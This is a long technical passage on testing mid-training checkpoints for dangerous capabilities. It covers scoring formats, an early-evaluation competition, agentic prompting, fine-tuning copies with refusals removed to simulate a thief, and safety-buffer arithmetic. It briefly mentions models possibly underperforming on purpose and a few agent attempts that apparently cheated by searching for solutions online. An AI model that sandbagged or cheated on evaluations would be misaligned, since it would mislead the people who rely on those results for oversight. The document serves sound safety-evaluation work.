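A model can fail multiple-choice questions in the usual format even when it knows the answers. The prompt contains a question and four options labelled A to D. The test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters and counts the item as correct if the right letter has the highest. To do well, the model has to match an option to its label and then predict the label, and it gets little practice at this from ordinary text.

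*NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, is a report by the organisers and winners of a competition on testing models early in training. It reports that in the first 200 billion tokens of training, models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights scored around 25% on letter-choice MMLU, which is what guessing gives. Larger models did not consistently outscore smaller ones.

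A different format produced rising curves on the same questions. The prompt leaves out the options and ends with "Answer:". The software then takes the full text of each option and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$s_i = \sum_{t} \log p\left(y^{(i)}_t \mid q,\; y^{(i)}_1, \ldots, y^{(i)}_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y^{(i)}_t$ is token $t$ of option $i$. The model's answer is the option with the highest $s_i$. TII suggests that this works earlier in training because continuing a question with its answer is close to what the model does in pretraining.

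Full-answer scoring favours short options. Suppose the model gives each token of a two-token option a probability of 0.1, so the option's probability is 0.01. In a six-token option, the first two tokens also get 0.1 and the other four get 0.8, so its probability is about 0.004. The longer option scores lower even though none of its tokens is less likely than those of the shorter one. Dividing each option's summed log-probability by its number of tokens reverses the result, but can favour long options whose last words are easy to guess. Options such as "none of the above" also make no sense when the other options aren't in the prompt. Full-answer scoring therefore suits factual questions with short, self-contained answers.

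No prompt format is best throughout a run. *No Second Run* reports HumanEval scores under several formats. In one, the model sees three solved examples and then continues a bare function heading. In others, it receives a written instruction, with or without the examples and with or without the heading already filled in. The scores and the ranking of the formats changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. A developer that kept using the format that scored best early in the run could therefore underestimate later checkpoints.

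The team therefore tested each checkpoint in every available format and kept the highest score. This suits a safety test, since a thief could also choose the prompt that works best, but it raises scores slightly through luck. With five equally good formats, each with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 3.5 points on average if the errors were independent. The real excess is smaller because the formats share the same problems, and overestimating capability is the more cautious error in a safety test. The set of formats should stay the same throughout the run, because adding more would raise scores somewhat even if the model had stopped learning.

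### Credit for probability

Pass-or-fail scoring hides changes in probability, which is one reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a checkpoint gives the right option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong one 0.30. A later checkpoint gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Both checkpoints fail the item, but the later one is much closer to passing.

One of the winning teams in TII's competition, Noor, captured this with a confidence margin:

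$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{right option}) - \max \log p(\text{wrong option})$$

In the example, the margin rises from −1.10 to −0.22, using natural logarithms. The model gets the item right once the margin passes zero. Another team, Morai, subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong options rather than the highest one.

The subtraction matters. A third team, Shaikespear, scored only the log-probability of the right answer, averaged over its tokens, and this did worse than plain accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model that becomes more fluent in scientific prose gives higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers. If both probabilities double, the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.69 while the margin stays the same. A developer that tracked only the log-probabilities of right answers on a biology test might therefore conclude that the model had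 learned more biology when it had only become more fluent.

### The competition on early testing

TII held the competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and asked teams to design science tests that work early in training. It supplied checkpoints from throughout the training of six models, a deep and a wide design at each of three sizes (0.5, 1 and 3 billion weights). It held back some checkpoints so that teams couldn't tailor their tests to all of them. Twelve of the 128 registered teams produced at least one valid entry.

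Each test received a score made up of three parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,Q + 0.1\,R + 0.4\,S$$

$Q$, signal quality, is high if results rise steadily from one checkpoint to the next. $R$, ranking consistency, compares how the deep and wide models rank between 100 and 200 billion tokens with how they rank later in training, up to a trillion tokens. $S$, scientific compliance, is the average lead of a model trained on scientific data over one trained only on web pages.

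| Test | $Q$ | $R$ | $S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, log-probability of right answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| SciKnowEval (scientific knowledge) | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Shaikespear's own set of university exam questions | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

These are Shaikespear's results, all with full-answer scoring and, except where marked otherwise in the table, plain accuracy. Morai reached a higher score of 0.801 by combining its margin with a filter, which kept the half of the MMLU questions on which the probability of the right answer rose most between the first and last checkpoints. The margin alone scored 0.72. Noor also filtered, keeping only scientific questions on which the margin tended to rise during training.

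The filters make the results look better than they are. A test made of questions on which six models improved will show improvement on checkpoints from the same six models. Holding back some checkpoints reduces this bias somewhat, but nobody reports a trial on an unrelated run. The filters also remove questions that a safety test needs. Morai's filter discards any question that stayed too hard throughout, and a dangerous task looks just as hard until shortly before a model can do it. The team also noticed that its filter tended to discard questions with long answers.

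A benchmark score can rise smoothly throughout a training run without measuring knowledge of chemistry. HellaSwag had better signal quality and more consistent rankings than the science tests, but it scored zero for scientific compliance because the science-trained model did no better on it than the web-trained one. Measuring relevance separately was the competition's most useful idea for safety testing. A developer could apply it to a weapons test by comparing two small models, one trained with the relevant scientific literature and one without it, and keeping only the items on which their scores differ.

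### Agent tasks without fine-tuning

None of these methods covers tasks that a model has to carry out step by step. For those, a base model usually fails on the format before it gets to the work. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, describe a way around this that leaves the weights unchanged. Their method, ASAP, presents the task as a half-written log for the model to continue:

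1. The log opens with the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt at it. Each step consists of a short piece of reasoning, a command and the computer's reply.
2. The base model continues the log with its own reasoning and a command.
3. The test software stops the model there, runs the command and adds the real reply to the log.
4. This goes on until the model submits its work or reaches the limit of 30 steps.
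5. If the model submits without having changed any file, or repeats a command without making progress, it gets one short hint. If it makes the same mistake again, the attempt ends.

The layout of the log alone made a large difference. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to repair, the base model of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% per attempt when the log was in JSON, a strict data format. It solved 33.0% when the log used ordinary headings for the reasoning and labelled tags for the commands. Another base model, MiMo-V2.5, went from 14.7% to 42.0% with the same change, so a developer that tried only JSON would have missed most of what either model could do.

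The opening steps also helped; without them, the two models solved 24% and 28% of the tasks. The steps show the model how to proceed, but they may also show where the relevant files are, so some of the gain may come from help with the task itself. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because longer openings sometimes contained parts of the solution. Using openings from a different source changed the scores by at most 3 points. Six base models appeared to cheat by looking for the solution online in only 17 of 24,000 attempts.

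Qin and colleagues then applied ASAP to nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-weight model. Each checkpoint attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times. In each of the first four training stages, they tested one checkpoint two thirds of the way through and another at the end. The last two columns show the change between these two checkpoints, in percentage points, for ASAP and for a combined score on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

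| Stage | New in this stage | ASAP score at the end | Change, ASAP | Change, ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General pretraining | not stated | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Learning-rate decay, better data | 10.15% | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | Records of agents at work, 32,000-token texts | 27.30% | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | 128,000-token texts | 29.95% | +1.10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 256,000-token texts | 30.65% | not tested | not tested |

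Judging by the ordinary tests, the model had almost stopped improving in stages 1 and 3, but its results on agent tasks were still rising. The ASAP gains in stages 2 and 4 are less certain. With 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to about 0.7 points in stage 2 and 1 point in stage 4, so chance could account for either gain.

The steps of each attempt also help to explain a low score. Between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 2, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, so formatting was no longer the main obstacle. But at the end of stage 2, only 36% of attempts produced a usable change to the code, and only 10% solved the task. A score based on valid commands would have been close to perfect at that point, despite the low success rate. In stage 3, the model began to edit files and test its work far more often, and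 the success rate almost tripled.

The ASAP score rose from 10% at the end of stage 2 to 27% one stage later, and the earlier score gave no indication of this rise. Stage 3 introduced the new agent data and the longer texts together, so their effects can't be separated. But to predict the rise, a developer would have needed to train a copy of the model on them.

To see whether ASAP scores agree with scores after fine-tuning, Qin and colleagues gave four finished base models from Qwen and Gemma the same light SFT on 70,000 examples. They did not use the nine checkpoints for this test.

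| Base model | ASAP, per attempt | After light SFT, per attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 3.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 12.22 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 11.58 |

The four models stayed in the same order after SFT, although the last two had scored almost the same before it. Qin and colleagues rightly call this a consistency check and do not claim that ASAP predicts results after post-training. Four widely spaced models are also much more likely to stay in order than neighbouring checkpoints of one run. For a safety test, the gains from SFT matter more than the order. ASAP had already brought out nearly everything that the light SFT did in the two stronger models, but well under half in the two weaker ones. A low ASAP score is therefore poor evidence that a checkpoint would stay weak after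 fine-tuning.

### Lowering the pass mark

The simplest adjustment is to keep the same test and lower the score that triggers an alarm. To choose that score, the developer needs records of how much earlier models improved between the checkpoint and the end of training. In this invented case, the developer has tested three earlier models on the same tasks, halfway through training and again at the end.

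| Earlier model | Halfway checkpoint | Finished model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 38% | 16 points |
| B | 27% | 46% | 19 points |
| C | 31% | 50% | 19 points |

Suppose the capability threshold for a finished model is 60%. The average gap is 18 points, so the developer might set the mark for a halfway checkpoint at 60 − 18 = 42%. A new checkpoint scores 39%, and training continues.

An average gap is the wrong number to use, because about half of all future gaps will probably be larger. The three gaps have a standard deviation of 1.73 points. If gaps follow a normal distribution, the next one has a 95% chance of being below

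$$18 + 2.92 \times 1.73 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 23.8$$

points. The factor 2.92 comes from Student's t-distribution and is this large because three runs are so few. The mark then falls to about 36%, and the checkpoint at 39% raises the alarm.

Even this margin covers only runs that resemble the earlier ones, and gaps vary far more when the recipe changes. On SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues measured 34.2% for the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model and 49.4% for its post-trained version, a gap of 15.2 points. Subtracting that gap from a threshold of 60% would set the mark for the next base model at 44.8%. The MiMo-V2.5 base model scored 37.7%, well below the mark, but its post-trained version reached 74.0%. The two models come from different companies, and the base and post-trained versions were tested in different formats, so one developer's own models would probably vary less.

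The gap between a model's score at the end of pretraining and its finished score can still vary a good deal. In the household-instruction test by Chang and colleagues, AI2's largest OLMo 2 model gained 22.9 points over that period, while the Olmo 3 model of the same size gained only 12.2. If the threshold for the finished model were 40%, subtracting the OLMo 2 gap would have set the alarm for Olmo 3 at about 17%. Olmo 3 scored 31.0% at the end of pretraining and finished at 43.2%, so the alarm would have been correct. If the models had appeared in the opposite order, the alarm would have been set at about 28%. The OLMo 2 model scored 17.7% at the end of pretraining, so it would not have triggered the alarm, even though it finished at 40.6%. A developer that has added new data or a new kind of RL since its last model should therefore widen the margin or stop relying on the old gaps.

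If the developer also uses easier items for checkpoints, it must make a second assumption, that success on them depends on the same skill as success on the hard ones. This assumption can fail, as it did with Shaikespear's exam questions, which mixed facts to memorise with difficult calculations. Accuracy levelled off early, and the team thinks this was because the models soon learned the facts but never managed the calculations. A developer that tested only the facts would have seen fast progress and then a plateau, and would have learned nothing about the models' ability to do the calculations.

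To check whether easy items can substitute for hard ones, the developer can group finished models that did equally well on the easy items and compare their scores on the hard ones. If the hard-item scores are close together within each group, the easy items are a reasonable substitute. If the scores vary widely, for example from 5% to 50%, the models differ in some skill that the easy items do not measure. This check needs a fair number of models, at least some of which succeed at the hard items.

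A lower mark also stops working when the threshold is low. If a 15% success rate on a hacking task would already be a concern and the usual gap is 18 points, the mark is below zero. Every checkpoint then triggers the alarm, including one that has learned nothing about hacking.

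## Fine-tuning the checkpoint before testing it

Easier tasks and finer scoring can show that a checkpoint is improving, but not how capable a thief could make it with a few days and some computing power. To measure that, the developer has to train a copy of the checkpoint further and test the result, as Anthropic committed to doing in 2023.

### The procedure

1. Copy the checkpoint, and either pause the main run or let it continue.
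2. If the learning rate is still high, lower it in a decay branch, on the late data if that is ready. Keep an undecayed copy as well.
3. Fine-tune the copy on example conversations and records of tool use until it follows instructions, writes valid commands and stops when it has finished.
4. Reduce refusals. Leave harmlessness examples out of the training data, and add examples in which the model answers requests like those in the test.
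5. Train the copy on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, or use RL on problems whose answers software can check.
6. Test the copy with the best available prompts and tools. Keep the scores from before each round of fine-tuning.
7. Take a reference model through the same steps and compare the results.

Steps 3 and 4 match the minimum in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. When a model needs a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic promises at least "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates". Staff must also test a version without harmlessness training and consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as expert prompting, further fine-tuning, or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task with tools). The model passes only if researchers with enough resources to stand in for such an attacker can't get sufficiently useful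 results from it. The minimum doesn't include RL, and the policy doesn't specify how much data to use for fine-tuning.

Step 4 matters even for a checkpoint that has had no harmlessness training, because it may have learned to refuse requests from chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data. A thief could easily remove these refusals. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that 1% of the training cost would "almost certainly" be enough to undo harmlessness training.

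The reference model in step 7 shows how good the procedure is. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 50% on a hacking test when it was finished, but its checkpoint from the end of pretraining scores 35% after going through steps 2 to 6. The procedure has missed 15 percentage points that full post-training brought out, so a score of 40% for the new checkpoint is probably too low as well.

### What a low score leaves open

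The amount of fine-tuning determines how much a developer can conclude from the result.

| Fine-tuning | What a high score shows | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short probe on general instructions and tool use | The ability is cheap to bring out | The model may need practice at the task, or at long reasoning |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | Someone with similar data could bring the ability out, unless the data gave away the answers | The model may need RL, or better data than the developer had |
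| Full post-training recipe | The developer could already build a product with this ability | A different recipe might work better |

If a checkpoint passes the test after brief fine-tuning, the developer knows it has the capability and can skip the more expensive methods. A failure shows only that this amount of fine-tuning was not enough. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, began to solve software tasks only after longer fine-tuning.

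Even the full recipe can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Developers tune their recipes for finished base models, and some of Bansal and colleagues' RL runs on early checkpoints did not improve the model at all. None of the three methods shows what the rest of pretraining will add. A model might also underperform on purpose, and fine-tuning cannot rule this out with certainty.

### Comparing models that have had the same preparation

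A checkpoint and a reference model may have been trained on different amounts of data that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They studied ordinary training data in a form similar to the test's, such as questions with answers, which developers increasingly include in pretraining. They did not study leaked test questions.

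They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such data. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\; \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is the accuracy, $C$ is the pretraining compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. Scores begin to rise once $\log C$ passes $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models.

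They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data and tested it again. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens). For mathematics, they used about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens).

| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal fine-tuning (points) | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
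| | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| | ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| | HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| Older models with one pass of task training over the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from a control experiment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some older models an artificial head start by training them on similar tasks, then removed it by fine-tuning all the models equally. The head start was about as large as the newer models' lead, so such training can plausibly explain that lead.

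The ARC and HellaSwag rows suggest that much of the lead came from practice with lettered multiple-choice questions. With full-answer scoring, newer models were ahead by only 0.1 and 1.2 points on these two tests. When the same questions came with lettered options, the lead grew to more than 11 points.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is in much the same position as the older models, because data that resembles the tests often comes late in training. If it scores 7 points below a finished reference model on MMLU, the whole difference might come from having seen less of that data. For example, the older Pythia models scored no better than guessing at any size before fine-tuning, so more training compute seemed to bring no benefit, but after fine-tuning they followed nearly the same upward trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models.

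Fine-tuning also made abilities visible at much lower compute. Without it, MMLU scores began to rise at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. With fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, they began to rise at $5.6 \times 10^{21}$, and with 64,000 examples at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, a 23-fold reduction. If the same factors held within a single run, an ability that normally appears after 80% of the tokens would appear after about 34% with 6,400 examples and about 3% with 64,000. These estimates are only a rough guide because the measurements come from separate models of different sizes. Snell and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

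### Rankings after task-specific fine-tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later extended this approach to more tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion weights separately for each of 24 benchmarks that came with training data, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Each model went through a training set of at most 50,000 examples five times. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions.

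They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Before fine-tuning, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ordered about 76% of pairs the same way. Afterwards, $\tau$ averaged 0.76, which corresponds to 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

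Zhang and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before. Among models prepared the same way, one that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. In safety testing, a developer could therefore use a checkpoint's rank on harmless tests to learn something about its rank on a scarce or sensitive one.

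Zhang and colleagues name choosing checkpoints during pretraining as one use for their method, but their study supports this use only indirectly. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and models that differ so much are easy to rank, whereas checkpoints a few days apart are far more alike. The study also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Leaving them out probably makes the agreement look better than it would be in practice. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write an answer, and none tested a model working as an agent. A developer also can't tell from a ranking whether a checkpoint has crossed a capability threshold.

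Zhang and colleagues found that a base model's perplexity (which is calculated from the loss), measured before any fine-tuning, predicted its rank after fine-tuning with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The figure was only 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions. The result for base models suggests a check that takes little compute. If a later checkpoint has a lower loss than an earlier one but scores worse after fine-tuning, the developer should first suspect that something went wrong in the fine-tuning.

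### The objection that fine-tuning teaches the test

With enough data, a model could learn to pass almost any test. If a developer fine-tunes a checkpoint on a billion tokens of virology papers, its score on a virology test will probably rise, even if the papers were already in its pretraining data. A critic could say that the new score reflects the fine-tuning data rather than the checkpoint's capabilities.

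The answer depends on whether anyone else could do the same fine-tuning. If the papers are public, a thief could use them too, and the higher score is a fair measure of what stolen weights could do. If the developer trained on the test's own answers, or on secret instructions that experts wrote for it, the score is little evidence of what a thief could do without them. The objection is stronger for a product that customers can use only through the company's servers and can't fine-tune, but a mid-run evaluation is mainly about the weights.

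To guard against memorised answers, the developer fine-tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another that needs the same skill but shares no solutions with it. Splitting by topic is safer than splitting at random, because a random split can put one version of an exercise in the training set and another in the test set. The fine-tuning data does not have to match the test closely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions they had collected for MMLU also removed most of the newer models' lead on HellaSwag.

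Limiting the fine-tuning data keeps the experiment close to what an attacker could manage. The developer should set the limit before seeing any results and test the model at several amounts of data below it, because the slope of the learning curve matters as well as the final score. The limit should not be much lower than the amount an attacker could collect, because the developer would then avoid teaching the model the test but get more false negatives.

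A control model shows how much of the improvement comes from the data alone. In the following invented case, the control is an older model that the developer is confident lacks the ability. The developer fine-tunes the checkpoint and the control on the same examples, then tests both on held-out tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older control model | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
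| New checkpoint | 12% | 45% | 33 points |

The data alone accounts for about 4 points, and the other 29 depend on something in the new checkpoint that the control lacks. The two models looked almost the same before fine-tuning.

If the control had also reached 45%, there would be two possible explanations. The training data might reveal the test answers despite the split, in which case the developer would need a better test. Or the data might really teach the ability to any model of that quality. The data would then be dangerous in itself, and the new checkpoint would add little danger if models like the control were already freely available.

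### Models that become harder to fine-tune

The procedure assumes that a better base model stays better after fine-tuning, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

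They call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it by growing sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage increased with the length of pretraining. They also analysed a simple network that learns the features of its data one after another, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. It also makes noise of size $\gamma$ more harmful, which in a network of width $d$ adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. The net change is

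$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

which is negative, and therefore an improvement, only as long as $\sigma$ is greater than $2d\gamma^2$. Late in training only weak features remain to be learned, so further training makes the disturbed model worse. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, although less randomly.

The effect may not appear in the largest models. Springer and colleagues saw it in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens (some 2,500 per weight), but not in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens (about 430 per weight). Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model had about 170 tokens per weight at the end of general pretraining. If the effect depends on this ratio, that model would be well below the level at which it appeared in OLMo-1B, but nobody has established that the ratio is what matters. Springer and colleagues did not study RL.

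Their OLMo-1B checkpoints also had different learning rates, because they all came from one run in which the rate decayed. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this is much of the explanation. They point to sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from a low point. In the earlier example with one weight and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, the sharpness is $a$, and training is stable only while the learning rate is below $2/a$. A high rate therefore keeps the model out of sharp regions, and decay lets it move into them, where the same fine-tuning steps do more damage.

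SmolLM3-3B, a model trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay, fits this account. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began, and so did the amount it forgot in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion weights and acknowledge that their evidence for the link between decay and sharpness is correlational. Decay is probably not the only factor. Springer and colleagues also trained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer pretraining still made some of them worse after fine-tuning.

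Rofin and colleagues found that models forgot less with a lower fine-tuning rate, even among models that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well. They recommend the smallest rate that still gives good results on the task. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reduced forgetting by moving gradually from pretraining to instruction data, or by mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning. According to Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretraining settings also affect fine-tuned performance. They fine-tuned nine versions of a one-billion-weight model on six reasoning datasets, and the best base model was not always the best after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during pretraining, improved the fine-tuned scores.

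Fine-tuning may also become less predictable as pretraining continues. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo checkpoints more sensitive to small disturbances early in fine-tuning on GSM8K, which then lead to quite different models. A developer should therefore repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds and keep the highest score.

These results suggest that lowering the learning rate in step 2's decay branch improves the copy but may also make it forget more during fine-tuning. This is another reason to fine-tune an undecayed copy too. The developer should choose the fine-tuning rate separately for each copy, since a rate that suits an early checkpoint may damage a late one.

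The losses that Springer and colleagues measured in OLMo-1B were only 2% to 3%, far smaller than many of the gains from fine-tuning, so they are no reason to skip fine-tuning. But they mean that the newest checkpoint isn't always the most useful to a thief, so a company that has tightened security around its latest weights should protect the older ones too.

### What 1% of the training cost buys

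The 1% of training cost that Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for bringing out an ability covered prompting, tools and scaffolding as well as fine-tuning.

For AI2's 56-day Olmo 3 run, an allowance of 1% would be about 13 hours on the whole cluster, enough to process roughly 70 billion tokens at the speed of pretraining. The mathematics fine-tuning by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600 million tokens over three passes, so the allowance would cover it more than 100 times. A 10% decay branch from halfway through pretraining would take more than four times the allowance. A short probe therefore takes little compute, but decay can take far more than the fine-tuning that follows it.

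The full post-training recipe takes a much larger share of the compute. Olmo 3's post-training took nine days, or 16% of the run, though that figure overstates its share of the compute if part of the cluster stood idle. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3, so post-training was about 5% of the total cost. In July 2025, xAI described the RL for its model Grok 4 as "at pretraining scale". If that means equal amounts of compute, RL took about half of the total.

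The table applies these shares to a developer that runs the full recipe on four checkpoints. It assumes that each test needs as much compute as the finished model's post-training, and that the tests run on a second cluster a quarter the size of the main one.

| Post-training's share of the whole run | Extra compute for four checkpoints | Pretraining completed while one test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% of the run | 4% |
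| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 16% | 64% | 76% |
| 50% | 200% | all of it, with time to spare |

If full fine-tuning uses 1% of the pretraining run's compute, it is practical for every mid-run evaluation. At 16%, a test that starts halfway through pretraining would still be running when pretraining ended. For Olmo 3, the test would take 36 days, but the finished model would be ready about 34 days after the test began. At 50%, the four tests would use twice as much compute as the pretraining run.

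A second cluster as large as the main one would shorten the test to nine days. In that time the main run would process another 1.1 trillion tokens and go from 50% to about 70% of its pretraining. The developer could pause the main run instead, but its cluster would then sit idle unless the test used it. Adding processors doesn't shorten RL proportionally, because each step has to wait for the model's latest attempts.

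Fine-tuning is only part of the delay. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aims to finish the testing and the decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. A month would cover about two thirds of pretraining at Olmo 3's pace, or a sixth of a six-month pretraining run.

As RL grows, the 1% limit also covers a smaller share of post-training. It covers a fifth if post-training takes 5% of the total, but only a fiftieth if it takes half. An ability that needs the whole recipe would then fall outside the 2023 criterion at the checkpoint stage, even though the company intends to produce it within weeks. The criterion in version 2.2 is instead whether the model is likely to reach a threshold through "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large custom infrastructure.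 That limit is sensible for someone who steals the model, but it doesn't apply to the developer, which also needs to estimate what its own RL will add before it continues the run.

A developer that can't run the full post-training recipe at each checkpoint could compare the short probe with full post-training on an earlier model. After that model's release, when no decision depends on the result, it could run both on two or three saved checkpoints. The differences between the scores would show how much the probe misses at each stage, at least for models with a similar recipe.

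## Test intervals and safety margins

A test can underestimate a model's capabilities even if the developer fine-tunes the checkpoint well, and the model keeps improving until the next test. A safety margin has to cover both the underestimate and the improvement. Anthropic's 2023 scheme set a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold safety buffer, but Anthropic no longer uses it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, reports that the 2026 version of the policy dropped the commitment to pause and introduced general reports on risk. The arithmetic of the 2023 scheme still applies to any developer that tests at intervals.

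### The worst case between two tests

Let $D$ be the effective compute at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The alarm should then go off at $D/6$. In the worst case, a model is just below $D/6$ at one test and passes. By the next test it has four times as much effective compute, or about two thirds of $D$. The alarm goes off, and the model's effective compute can grow by only another factor of about 6/4 = 1.5 before it reaches $D$.

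That factor of 1.5 has to do two jobs. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during a test. The buffer also has to cover whatever a mid-run test fails to bring out. The scheme works only if

$$I \times g \times u \le B$$

The interval between tests is $I$, the buffer is $B$, and the growth in effective compute between saving the checkpoint and getting the result is $g$. The under-elicitation factor, $u$, is the model's real effective compute divided by the effective compute inferred from its test result.

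If the developer pauses the run for the test, $g$ is 1. Otherwise, $g$ depends on when the test starts. The table assumes a six-month run in which effective compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed, and a test that takes one month, which is the target Anthropic set in 2025.

| Test starts after | Growth during the test, $g$ | Largest $u$ the buffer can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.67 | 0.90 |
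| 3 months | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 4.5 months | 1.22 | 1.23 |

A value below 1 means the model could pass $D$ before the result arrives, even if the test misses nothing. At the halfway point, the margin allows the test to understate the model's effective compute by no more than about an eighth. Pausing training restores the full factor of 1.5 but leaves the cluster idle.

### A checkpoint that shows half its compute

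Suppose that the developer does pause, but the checkpoint scores like a model with half its effective compute, so $u$ is 2. Then

$$4 \times 1 \times 2 = 8 > 6$$

and the model can be a third above the level of real concern when the alarm goes off. A factor of 2 is not far-fetched. In the earlier calculation for a model with 70 billion weights, a learning rate that was still high made 1.4 trillion tokens of training look like 0.64 trillion, a factor of 2.2. A decay branch would remove most of that, but not the effect of missing data or fine-tuning.

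The condition describes the worst case, and a developer may be luckier. If the tests fall at random points relative to the warning level, on a scale where each doubling counts equally, the chance that the model has already passed $D$ when the alarm goes off is

$$\frac{\ln(I g u / B)}{\ln I}$$

with negative results counting as 0 and results above 1 as certainty. The table applies this to the 2023 scheme with a paused run.

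| Under-elicitation factor, $u$ | Worst case, as a multiple of $D$ | Chance of passing $D$ before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 21% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 100% |

### When the factor cancels out

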